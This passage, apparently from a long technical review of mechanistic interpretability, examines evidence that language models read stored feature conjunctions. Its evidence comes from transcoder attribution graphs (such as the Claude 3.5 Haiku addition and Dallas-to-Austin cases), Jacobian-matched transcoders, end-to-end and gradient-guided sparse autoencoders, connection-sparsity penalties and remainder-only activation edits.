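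An edge missing from a published diagram may still have a nonzero weight, however, because pruning may have removed it or the source may be inactive on that prompt. A researcher who finds the pattern should check the virtual weights from the parts to T, or split N's decoder into the parts and a remainder.

Older work relied on much weaker evidence. A 2024 study compared sparse autoencoder latents across layers and labelled the later ones as AND or OR gates based on how their activity correlated with that of earlier ones. This method would label both reader A, which computes the conjunction from its parts, and reader B, which reads a stored one, as AND gates. It would also give that label to a composite latent in the later layer's dictionary, even if the network had only carried blue and square forward unchanged. These correlations can suggest candidates for a graph, but they don't show which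 earlier latents feed a later one.

### Adding the last digits

The clearest evidence that later layers use a conjunction comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. On one path in the attribution graph, features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 feed a feature that fires when both conditions hold. This *lookup table feature*, so called because it acts like an entry in a memorized addition table, feeds features for sums ending in 5. Less precise paths estimate the size of the answer, for example through a feature for sums near 92, and the results combine to give 95.

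Ameisen and colleagues gave a reason why the network needs the middle step. If the stream holds only the separate digits, a transcoder feature that fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also fire for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. They call this the *parallelogram constraint*. The same limit stops a neuron from picking out only black circles and white triangles when colour and shape are coded separately.

The constraint can also be turned around to test for a stored interaction. A feature for sums ending in 5 fires for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 but not for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9. If r is its encoder vector, then

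r · h(6, 9) + r · h(7, 8) > r · h(6, 8) + r · h(7, 9)

so r · w is positive for the interaction between these digits. An additive code cannot produce this result. Normalization could in principle contribute, but it multiplies the whole activation by a single factor, and it is hard to see how that would select all ten pairs of final digits that give a 5. The researchers could also plot each feature's response to all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so they did not have to infer what it detects from a few examples of text.

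The direction that the later feature reads may not be specific to 6 and 9. Features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed features for answers ending in 5, so they may all write along a shared direction for "ends in 5". In that case, later layers read more than the separate digits, but can't tell which pair was added. The researchers at first mistakenly thought that a 6 + 9 feature detected sums ending in 5.

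They then inhibited groups of features by setting them to the negative of their original activations. Inhibiting the features for either final digit suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Inhibiting the lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

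Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same lookup features active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to supply the year 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the calculation is again 36 + 59. Suppressing the lookup features had only a weak direct effect on the prediction, but a larger one through the sum features. Replacing the lookup features with those for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

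This swap is more informative than inhibiting a digit, which would stop both readers A and B from responding. The swap leaves the digit features in place and changes what the lookup features write, and the answer changes accordingly. Because the edit replaces whole decoders, it doesn't by itself divide the lookup features' output into parts and remainder. The inequality partly fills this gap, because a reader that received only separate contributions from the two digits could not detect every sum ending in 5.

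Other downstream components can use the same lookup features for different purposes. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Lindsey and colleagues found that features for 4 + 5 push the model toward outputting 9. These features also combine with features that mark the expression as having more steps, and together they feed a path that uses the 9 to reach 27. The stored result is useful here because the next step requires it.

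### From Texas and "say a capital" to Austin

The best-known graph in the same paper looks just as conjunctive but supports a weaker conclusion. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with similar roles by hand. Features for Dallas, helped by features for "state", feed a Texas group. The word "capital" feeds a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. Texas and "say a capital" both feed a "say Austin" group. But both groups also promote "Austin" directly, and Dallas has an edge to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

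The edges whose absence would point to a conjunction are therefore present in the graph. Addition alone could produce the answer. Suppose Texas adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Houston, and "say a capital" adds 2 to the logits of Austin and Sacramento. Austin then gets 4 and the other two cities get 2 each. If these were the only candidates, Austin would have a probability of about 79 percent even without a "say Austin" feature. The "say Austin" group may only increase the lead that the parts already give Austin.

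The interventions fit both accounts. Inhibiting the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and inhibiting the "say a capital" features led to completions that weren't capitals. The researchers also suppressed the Texas features and activated features from similar prompts about other places. California features at twice their original strength gave "Sacramento" with 97 percent probability, and Georgia features at the same setting gave "Atlanta" with 78 percent. Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire gave "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but only at eight times their original strength.

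These results are good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. They don't show that it reads a combination of state and capital, because the additive account also predicts "Sacramento" when California replaces Texas. A better test would remove only the output of "say Austin" and leave Texas and "say a capital" unchanged. If this weakened the answer, it would show that the "say Austin" group contributes, but not that the pair has a separate direction, because the group's decoder could point in a direction along which both parts already promote "Austin".

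Interventions also confirm some edges in these graphs almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention frozen, inhibiting a source changes a directly connected target through the same fixed weights used to compute the edge. Effects further along the chain do test the graph, because the model may process the change differently from the transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the strongest evidence. They also report that graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are a selected group.

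### Conjunctions that only the transcoder contains

A transcoder may match a layer's outputs by a different mechanism than the layer itself uses. Ameisen and colleagues compared how small changes affected the original model and its corrected transcoder version. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

In a preliminary note, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the difference takes the form of a false conjunction. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input number separately:

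yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learned these two features for each number. Olah then made about 5 percent of the training data copies of one point, p, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that fires on p and writes p. Its features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

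The added feature can be a conjunction of the kind at issue. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 when all three inputs are 1, and 0 when only two are. This feature reproduces p with one active feature, whereas the layer itself uses three. Sparsity favours the merged feature, as it does in the composed dictionary for colours and shapes. Olah found that the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty predicted whether such features would form.

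This could produce the same pattern as a conjunction that later layers use. On the repeated point, three inputs feed a conjunctive node, the node feeds every later reader of y₁, y₂ or y₃, and the single-number features have no edges because they are inactive. But the layer has no mechanism that combines the three numbers. Splitting the decoder would reveal the mistake here, because p is the sum of the three directions that the single-number features should write, so no part of it lies outside their span.

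Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes. Their *Jacobians* are matrices that give the change in each output per unit of change in each input. At p, lowering x₁ by 0.1 lowers the true y₁ by 0.1 and leaves y₂ and y₃ alone. The conjunctive feature above would lower all three outputs by 0.1. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the matrices,

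‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

where the squared length sums over all entries. Computing full matrices would be expensive, so the training estimates this quantity by multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results. In the toy model the penalty removed the false feature, though the features for the three affected numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah acknowledged weaknesses in this remedy. A transcoder can match the Jacobian by adding features with large weights and very negative biases, which barely fire and so add little to the L1 penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a network with superposition, because a feature spread over ten neurons might contribute one large component to the Jacobian and nine small ones that come from whatever else those neurons represent. The Jacobian penalty also compares only one layer at a time. It can help establish that an MLP layer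 really computes a conjunction, but a later layer could still ignore the result.

Cross-layer transcoders can make the opposite mistake and hide a conjunction that the network does read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of single-step circuits.

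For example, suppose a network's first layer computes "blue and square" and its second layer combines the result with "large". A cross-layer transcoder could instead detect large blue squares in its first layer with ReLU(blue + square + large − 2) and write the result directly to the second layer's output. If all three attributes are 0 or 1 and "large" is already present in the first layer, the transcoder's output matches the network's for all eight combinations. A transcoder that followed the network's two steps would also need two active features for a large blue square, one for "blue and square" and one for the full combination, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer it. But in the first transcoder's graph, nothing reads the stored conjunction, although the network's second layer does.

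Shorter paths are also one reason to use cross-layer transcoders. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed a single prompt both ways, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues noted that the city and country features may reinforce each other along the way, which the merged graph cannot show.

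### Transcoder features that match single neurons

Comparing transcoder features with a model's neurons can show which features correspond to something in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) made this comparison for 13 open-source transcoders. They counted a feature as a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both had cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron.

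Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary, but in transcoders for the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for between 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activations, with the higher figure for the largest model. A neuron feature typically fired on only some of the inputs that activated its neuron. In one layer, the median neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron. The other features fitted the MLP's Jacobian poorly, varied more between training runs and stayed closer to their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that neuron features might be the only consistent structure that transcoders share with the MLP's neurons.

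Their own figures are a reason for some caution about the variation between runs. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In the largest dictionary, with a million features, 22,000 had a match, but only 10,500 of those were neuron features. The rest, more than half, corresponded to no single neuron, although they accounted for less than a quarter of the repeatable activity.

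Detecting a two-word phrase is closer to detecting a conjunction. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons. Units that detect combinations of words therefore seem to fall mostly outside the group with the best evidence of matching the model.

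A conjunctive feature that matches no single neuron may still be real. In the small networks that Newgas trained, the layer represented each pair of inputs as a direction across many neurons, and no neuron represented a particular pair. A transcoder that correctly recovered those directions would produce no features that match single neurons. However, a false conjunction like the one in Olah's toy model would not match a neuron either. A poor match to any single neuron is therefore not enough to reject a conjunctive feature, but it is a reason to check the feature's Jacobian and look for the feature in a second training run.

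The models in this comparison also have neurons that don't fit the simple account of a reader as one dot product and a threshold. Their MLP neurons are *gated*, which means that each takes two dot products and multiplies them:

activation = σ(g · x) (p · x)

Here g and p are two sets of input weights and σ is a nonlinear function. Suppose the first dot product is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is +1 for square and −1 for circle. With the SiLU, a common choice for σ, the neuron outputs about 0.73 for a blue square and 0.27 for a red circle. It outputs about −0.73 for a blue circle and −0.27 for a red square.

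The gated neuron is positive for exactly one diagonal pair of objects even though the code is additive, so the parallelogram constraint applies to transcoder features but not to gated neurons. This slightly weakens the argument from addition. The inequality still shows that the residual stream contains an interaction between the digits and that the transcoder feature reads it. But if Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons are gated, some could produce the same MLP output by multiplying separate readings of the digits, which is a different mechanism from the feature's. The swap from 9 + 6 to 9 + 9 makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because the answer changed while the digit features stayed in place.

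### Pairs of features in attention

Attention heads can also respond to a pair that no earlier layer has stored. The graphs described so far miss this because they freeze the attention patterns, so they show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this limitation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

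If sparse autoencoders describe the stream at the query and key positions as sums of latents, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the strength of latent *i* at the query position, bⱼ is the strength of latent *j* at the key position, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term contains the product aᵢbⱼ, so it is zero unless both latents are active. A head whose query side reads "blue" and whose key side reads "square" computes a conjunction across two positions, even if neither position has a direction for that conjunction. When the query and key positions are the same, both sides read the same activation, so the product can combine the colour and shape of a single object.

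In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later must complete "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a query latent for "Mary" interacted with a key latent for the token after "Mary". Query and key latents for the name of an aunt or uncle also interacted. Interactions across these two pairs, such as between the query latent for "Mary" and a key latent for the name of an aunt or uncle, were weak.

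If the heads read a single merged direction on each side, each side would be a sum of two parts, and multiplying them would give four products of similar size. The scores contained only two of these products, without the cross terms, so the heads appear to make two separate comparisons and add the results.

Other scores depend on the result of an earlier step. When "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads respond both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. An earlier head has already carried the information about "Aunt" to the token "Sally". Kamath and colleagues reduced the latents for the name of an aunt or uncle on "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required editing about 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensate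 when only a few change.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to option B because latents for a correct answer are active on "1945". An option's correctness depends on both the question and the option, so these heads read the result of a combination. Steering the "correct answer" latents on the three options changed which letter the model favoured. But the edits applied to whole latents, so they don't show whether the heads use a direction for correctness alone or one that also carries information about the date.

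For these attention graphs, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives accumulated larger errors across layers. As a result, attributions through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and a composite latent's decoder again includes its parts as well as any remainder, a problem that transcoders had reduced. To interpret an attention score, a researcher would have to split the decoders on both sides into parts and remainder before multiplying them. The product of two parts would then show what the head combines by itself, and any term that contains a remainder would show that the head reads a conjunction stored at one of the positions.

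## Evidence from dictionaries trained on downstream loss

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from the activations of one layer, so later layers have no influence on its latents. A researcher can give them influence by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, running the rest of the network on it, and training the SAE to keep the network's output the same. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, called SAEs trained this way *end-to-end SAEs*. They argued that an ordinary SAE uses much of its limited dictionary on patterns that reduce squared error but hardly affect the output.

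### Three losses

Write *a* for the activation at layer *l*, â for the SAE's reconstruction of it, and f₁, f₂, … for the strengths of the latents. The *local* loss is the usual one:

L_local = ‖a − â‖² + φ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Let y be the network's next-token probabilities on the original activation, and ŷ its probabilities on the reconstruction. The *end-to-end* loss replaces the squared error with the difference between the two:

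L_e2e = KL(ŷ, y) + φ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the SAE learns. The loss doesn't require â to resemble *a*.

This freedom is a risk, because the reconstruction might produce the right output by a route that the network does not normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a third loss, *end-to-end with downstream reconstruction*, which also compares the activations at later layers:

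L_e2e+ds = L_e2e + β/(L − l) × Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here L is the number of layers, and *k* runs over the layers between the SAE and the output. The vector a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer *k*, and â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation there when the network runs on the reconstruction. The number β sets the weight of these errors. The loss has no term for the error at the SAE's own layer.

### What the three losses produced in GPT-2 Small

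Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with each loss on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small before the attention heads of layer 6. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents. For a detailed comparison, they chose three SAEs that raised the model's next-token loss by similar amounts from its original value of 3.139.

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
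| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. The local SAE needed at least about twice as many active latents as the end-to-end SAEs to preserve the output this well. With equal numbers of active latents, both end-to-end methods raised the loss by less than 45 percent of the increase from local training. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, but giving the local SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve it.

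The local SAE's decoder directions were also more tightly clustered. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. The average was 0.166 higher for the local SAE than for the purely end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than for the SAE with downstream reconstruction. Such clusters often come from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several similar latents.

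Some of the split latents look like combinations of a word and its context. One region of the local dictionary had separate latents for "led by", "directed by", "killed by" and similar phrases. In the same region, latents from the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. The region had 31 local latents and 20 from the downstream SAE, and a region for the word "at" had 19 and 11. Those ratios are close to the ratio of the two dictionaries' sizes, so the difference in how broadly the latents fire is more informative than the counts. In another region, though, the latents trained with downstream reconstruction may have been the more specific ones.

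Even if the broader latents are a real effect, a smaller and sparser dictionary is not necessarily closer to the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about counts of live latents, which measure how much of a dictionary is in use. The purely end-to-end SAE, for example, produced output as accurate as the local SAE's, but its activations at every later layer were much further from the originals. This was partly because its reconstructions were shorter. Apart from the first token position, they were on average only 31 percent as long as the originals, compared with 92 percent for the local SAE. Layer normalization can compensate for short vectors, so they reduce the sparsity penalty with little loss of output accuracy. But correcting for length did not remove the difference between the methods.

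Two purely end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, although they reproduced the output equally well. Local SAEs learned similar latents from different seeds, as did SAEs trained with downstream reconstruction. Many different dictionaries can therefore match the output, so a conjunction that appears in only one purely end-to-end dictionary may be weak evidence about the network.

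### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments confirmed that using the model's output during training improves the trade-off between sparsity and loss, but they also suggest that much of the improvement doesn't require a new set of latents. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, this took about half as long as training with both terms throughout. It performed as well or better at three of four sparsity levels, but worse at the sparsest, with 20 active latents.

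Across the settings tested, the short finetune closed 20 to 50 percent of the loss gap left by ordinary training. Small adapters attached after the SAE also helped, but they added little when combined with the finetune. Even a rank-two correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half of the benefit. Karvonen concluded that ordinary SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. If so, the lower loss of an end-to-end SAE is weak evidence that it has found the features later layers read.

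Fully end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than the others on several tests in SAEBench, a benchmark for dictionaries, although their next-token loss was similar. One of these tests, RAVEL, is relevant to conjunctions because it checks whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's location, without changing another, such as the language spoken there. A dictionary that merged the two attributes would score badly, so the low score is not evidence that end-to-end training separates them.

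Karvonen offered two other possible explanations for the low scores. End-to-end training has to process text in order, so it can't shuffle activations from different documents, and Karvonen suspected that the resulting correlations lowered the scores. Increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 during the short finetune made little difference, but this did not test full end-to-end training. Karvonen also suggested that the benchmark may give higher scores to tidy features even when the network's own features are more entangled.

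The evidence on interpretability is similarly mixed. Braun and colleagues found that automated explanations worked at least as well for latents trained with downstream reconstruction as for local ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that three human raters found end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than ordinary ones. The paper also cites a finding that end-to-end latents affect the output less than ordinary ones, possibly because the SAE exploits parts of the activation space that the network rarely uses.

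### When two dictionaries have the same downstream loss

In the blue-square problem, a composed dictionary and a product dictionary can produce the same reconstruction. The later layers receive only that reconstruction, so downstream loss can't distinguish the two dictionaries when their reconstructions match, even though end-to-end training seems well suited to the problem because it includes those layers.

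In the earlier example, blue and square have perpendicular directions and the network stores no interaction. Both dictionaries reconstruct a blue square exactly, so every later neuron and attention head computes the same thing with either one. The KL term and the reconstruction errors at later layers are therefore zero for both. The losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is about 1.41 for the composed dictionary and 2 for the product dictionary, so the composed dictionary has the lower loss, as it does under local training.

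The same argument applies to any loss that depends on the dictionary only through its reconstruction, no matter how heavily it weights the directions that matter for the output. Limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing their strength doesn't help, since the composed dictionary needs one active latent and the product dictionary needs two.

End-to-end training can change the result when its best reconstruction differs from the local one. If later layers read colour but ignore shape, the end-to-end SAE can leave out shape and use one latent for blue at strength 1, which incurs a lower sparsity penalty than either dictionary above. A local SAE still has to rebuild the shape, so it will keep the "blue square" latent. This may be why some of the latents for "by" became broader. If later layers make little use of the difference between "led by" and "directed by" at that position,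 preserving it does little to lower the SAE's loss.

In the four-object example, however, later layers read the two attributes separately. Apollo Research, where most of the Braun team worked, did not claim that existing methods solve this example. Its researchers listed end-to-end SAEs among the techniques that use more information about the network, but doubted that the standard version of any public technique handled all their examples. When a reader asked specifically about the composition problem, they agreed that transcoders and *crosscoders* (dictionaries trained on several layers at once) struggle with it much as ordinary SAEs do. The equal-loss argument explains why end-to-end SAEs also struggle with it.

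### Remainders that nothing reads

End-to-end training is more informative when the network stores an interaction. A local SAE is penalized for leaving out the conjunction remainder because the omission increases the squared error, whereas a purely end-to-end SAE is penalized only if the remainder affects the output.

In the earlier example with two readers, the activation of a blue square is u + v + w, where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length one. Reader A computes the conjunction from u and v, while reader B reads the stored conjunction w. Suppose these readers are the only components that affect the output, each has a separate effect on it, and the sparsity penalty is small. Then the latent that gives the lowest training loss for a blue square depends on which readers the network contains.

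| Readers in the network | Direction of the local latent | Direction of the end-to-end latent | Remainder's share of the end-to-end latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | u + v + w | u + v | 0 |
| B only | u + v + w | w | 1 |
| Both | u + v + w | u + v + w | 1/3 |

The share is the fraction of the latent's squared length that lies outside the span of u and v. For the local latent, it is one third in every row. With reader A alone, dropping w lowers the latent's strength from 1.73 to 1.41 without changing the output, so the sparsity penalty favours dropping it. Limiting only the number of active latents does not favour dropping w, so an SAE trained that way could keep some of w in its latent by chance.

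All three end-to-end dictionaries contain a latent that fires only for blue squares. This is true even with A alone, when nothing reads a stored conjunction, because A's output depends on blue and square together. The latent's existence is therefore still poor evidence that later layers read a conjunction direction, but the latent's own direction now depends on what those layers read.

Downstream reconstruction weakens this effect. The residual stream carries w forward unless a later layer cancels it, so a reconstruction without w has nearly the same error at each later layer. The loss penalizes that error even if nothing reads w. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that the extra terms might encourage less important features. The purely end-to-end loss removes the incentive to keep an unread remainder but gives unstable dictionaries, while adding downstream reconstruction makes them more stable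 but keeps some of that incentive. Karvonen's version keeps the incentive more directly because it retains the squared error at the SAE's own layer and gives it the same weight as the KL term.

In layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, an SAE trained with downstream reconstruction dropped a direction that hardly matters. The activations vary most along this direction, with extreme values at the first token. The local SAE had 593 latents in a cluster pointing away from this direction, while the SAE trained with downstream reconstruction had only 2 in the same region. After the first token, that SAE's reconstructed values along the direction had a correlation of only 0.262 with the original values.

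Braun and colleagues then tested whether the network used the lost information. At every position after the first, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated position in another text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions of greatest variation they tested. The later layers apparently barely use the direction the SAE dropped. The weight β on downstream reconstruction was 0.05 at this layer, compared with 2.5 at layer 6, so training put unusually little pressure on the SAE to keep the direction. The direction is also unrelated to conjunctions, but the same comparison would work for a remainder.

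### Comparing the remainder in local and end-to-end dictionaries

To make that comparison, a researcher could first measure w and its remainder w⊥ from matched inputs that vary only in colour and shape. The next step is to pass the same activations through a local SAE and an end-to-end SAE, and compute the interaction again from the average reconstructions. If ŵ is this second interaction, the retained share of the remainder is

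(ŵ · w⊥) / ‖w⊥‖²

The retained share equals 1 if the reconstruction preserves the remainder and 0 if it drops the remainder. Using reconstructions avoids the need to match latents across the two dictionaries. In the example with reader A, the retained share is 1 for the local SAE and 0 for the end-to-end SAE. With reader B, it is 1 for both.

If the local SAE keeps the remainder and the end-to-end SAE drops it, the output on the training data probably doesn't depend much on the remainder. If both keep it, later layers probably use it, at least when the sparsity penalty discourages keeping it. A retained share of 0.31 in layer 6 could simply be shrinkage, with the purely end-to-end SAE shortening everything equally, so the researcher should compare the remainder with other directions in the same reconstruction. Repeating the measurement with several seeds would show whether the result depends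 on a particular dictionary.

The retained share can also be low because the reconstruction produces the same effect by a different route. Suppose A and B both promote the same token, and A's output has twice the effect. The smallest reconstruction with the same total effect makes blue and square slightly stronger and keeps only about 56 percent of w, even though B reads all of w in the original network. A high share still doesn't identify the reader, but splitting the later weights into their responses to the parts and to the remainder could.

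Neither Braun and colleagues nor Karvonen measured a conjunction remainder in their dictionaries. Braun and colleagues released their SAEs, so a first version of the comparison on GPT-2 Small would not require training new ones.

### Using gradients to choose latents

Besides running the rest of the network, training can use gradients to take later layers into account. A gradient gives the rate at which the next-token loss changes as the activation moves in each direction, so it indicates which directions matter near a particular activation. Olmo and colleagues found that random changes of equal size to an activation, which squared error treats alike, could differ in effect by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on their direction.

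Olmo and colleagues used the gradient to choose which latents may be active. Their starting point was the TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. In their *gradient SAE*, latent *i* competes with the score

zᵢ + β zᵢ |g · dᵢ|

where zᵢ is its strength before the selection, dᵢ is its decoder direction and g is the gradient of the next-token loss. Here β controls how much the gradient counts, and they set it to 100,000. The second term estimates how much removing the latent would change the loss. Training still minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction and has no penalty on connections between features.

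In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs preserved the output slightly better than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents. When Olmo and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations, the probability of the tokens it pointed toward rose on average more than five times as much as for TopK latents. This makes the latents more useful for steering, but a composite latent's effect and gradient score can still both come from its parts.

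The effect on a remainder w depends on how the dictionary stores it. If w has its own latent and later layers don't read w, the gradient along w is zero and the latent will rarely be among the top *k*. But if w is part of a composite latent with blue and square, their contribution to the score can put that latent in the top *k*, and the squared error then trains the latent to reconstruct w as well.

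Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used gradients between training runs instead of within them. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must rebuild the activation using only its own latents. The smallest dictionary therefore needs general latents, which reduces the tendency to form combinations. After each run, Martin-Linares and Ling scored each latent in the smallest dictionary by multiplying its strength by the gradient along its direction. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total score and began the next run with those latents' encoder directions fixed.

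Seven such cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B left a core of 197 latents that had survived the last two selections. SAEs built around this core did better on several SAEBench tests. But like the gradient SAE, this method minimizes reconstruction error during training and does not penalize connections. Its score also gives a composite latent credit for its parts. If the method does tend to separate blue from square, the nested dictionaries are a more likely cause than the gradients. Nested dictionaries would favour general latents whether or not later layers read them separately.

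### Penalizing connections between features

Since two dictionaries with identical reconstructions have the same downstream loss, a method that separates them has to look at how the latents connect to later features. Apollo Research suggested decomposing several layers together and penalizing the connections between their features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a single MLP layer. They trained one SAE on the layer's input x and another on its output m, using the loss

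‖x − x̂‖² + ‖m − m̂‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent *i* changes with input latent *j* when the input SAE's reconstruction passes through the MLP and then the output SAE's encoder. Each SAE allows *k* active latents per token, and only pairs of active latents count as connections, so each token has at most k² connections.

In the language model Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large connections while only slightly worsening reconstruction and next-token loss. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in copies with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up structure learned in training. A rate of change describes only small changes, but here it was usually accurate for large ones too. For 97.7 percent of the pairs Farnik and colleagues sampled, it almost exactly predicted the effect of lowering an input latent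 by 1, when the latent's typical strength was 2.5.

This is the only one of these SAE methods that penalises connections during training, but the penalty doesn't favour the product dictionary in the simplest case. Suppose the MLP reads blue and square separately and writes them at equal strength to two perpendicular output directions. If the decoder directions have length one, the connections active on a blue square add up as follows.

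| Input dictionary | Output dictionary | Active connections | Sum of their sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 2 of size 1 | 2 |
| Composed | Separate | 2 of size 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Composed | Composed | 1 of size 1 | 1 |

The composed dictionaries have the lowest penalty even though the MLP treats colour and shape independently. The composed input latent is stronger, at √2, so each of its connections can be weaker because less effect per unit of strength is enough.

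Penalizing *attributions*, the connections multiplied by the strengths of the input latents, would correct for that but still wouldn't favour the separate latents. If blue contributes *p* to a later feature and square contributes *q*, the separate latents have a penalty of |p| + |q| and the merged latent has |p + q|, which is never larger. When each later feature reads only one of the two attributes, the penalties are equal, and the activation penalty again favours the merged latent. Penalizing the number of active connections doesn't help either, because a merged latent connects only to features that at least one of its parts already connects to.

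Separate latents have an advantage only across different inputs, because a single "blue" latent can serve every shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, the separate dictionaries in this example need 20 connections in total. Composed input latents need 200 connections to separate output latents, or 100 to composed ones. A penalty on the number of distinct connections used anywhere in the dataset would therefore favour the separate dictionaries. In the four-object example, fully separate and fully composed dictionaries need four connections each, but the separate ones need fewer once a later layer reads colour alone, because it then needs input from two composed latents instead of one separate latent.

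Such a count is hard to optimize directly because it changes in jumps, and even the smoother attribution penalties have caused trouble. In the discussion of the four-object example, one of its authors reported that optimizing attributions for sparsity was painful and that the results were very sensitive to the training settings. The author was describing a project on decomposing weights and warned that an ordinary SAE might behave differently. A commenter thought that training dictionaries on attributions was promising but that nobody seemed to have tried it on larger models.

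## Evidence from interventions on activations

A later neuron's weights show how strongly it would respond to a conjunction remainder, but not whether that response changes what the network does. Researchers can test this by editing the activation, running the remaining layers and seeing how the output changes. Most published experiments of this kind edit whole latents or groups of latents, whose directions mix the parts with any remainder, so a direct test would need to edit the remainder alone.

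### Editing only the remainder

On paper, two edits distinguished readers A and B: removing the stored conjunction from a blue square, and adding it to a blue circle. In a real model, both need an estimate of the remainder w⊥ at a particular layer and token position. Because w⊥ is perpendicular to u and v, the average activations for red circles, blue circles and red squares all have the same component along it, and only the average for blue squares differs. If n is the unit vector along w⊥, the removal edit resets a blue square's component along n to the value that the other three objects share:

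h′ = h − (n · (h − h₀)) n

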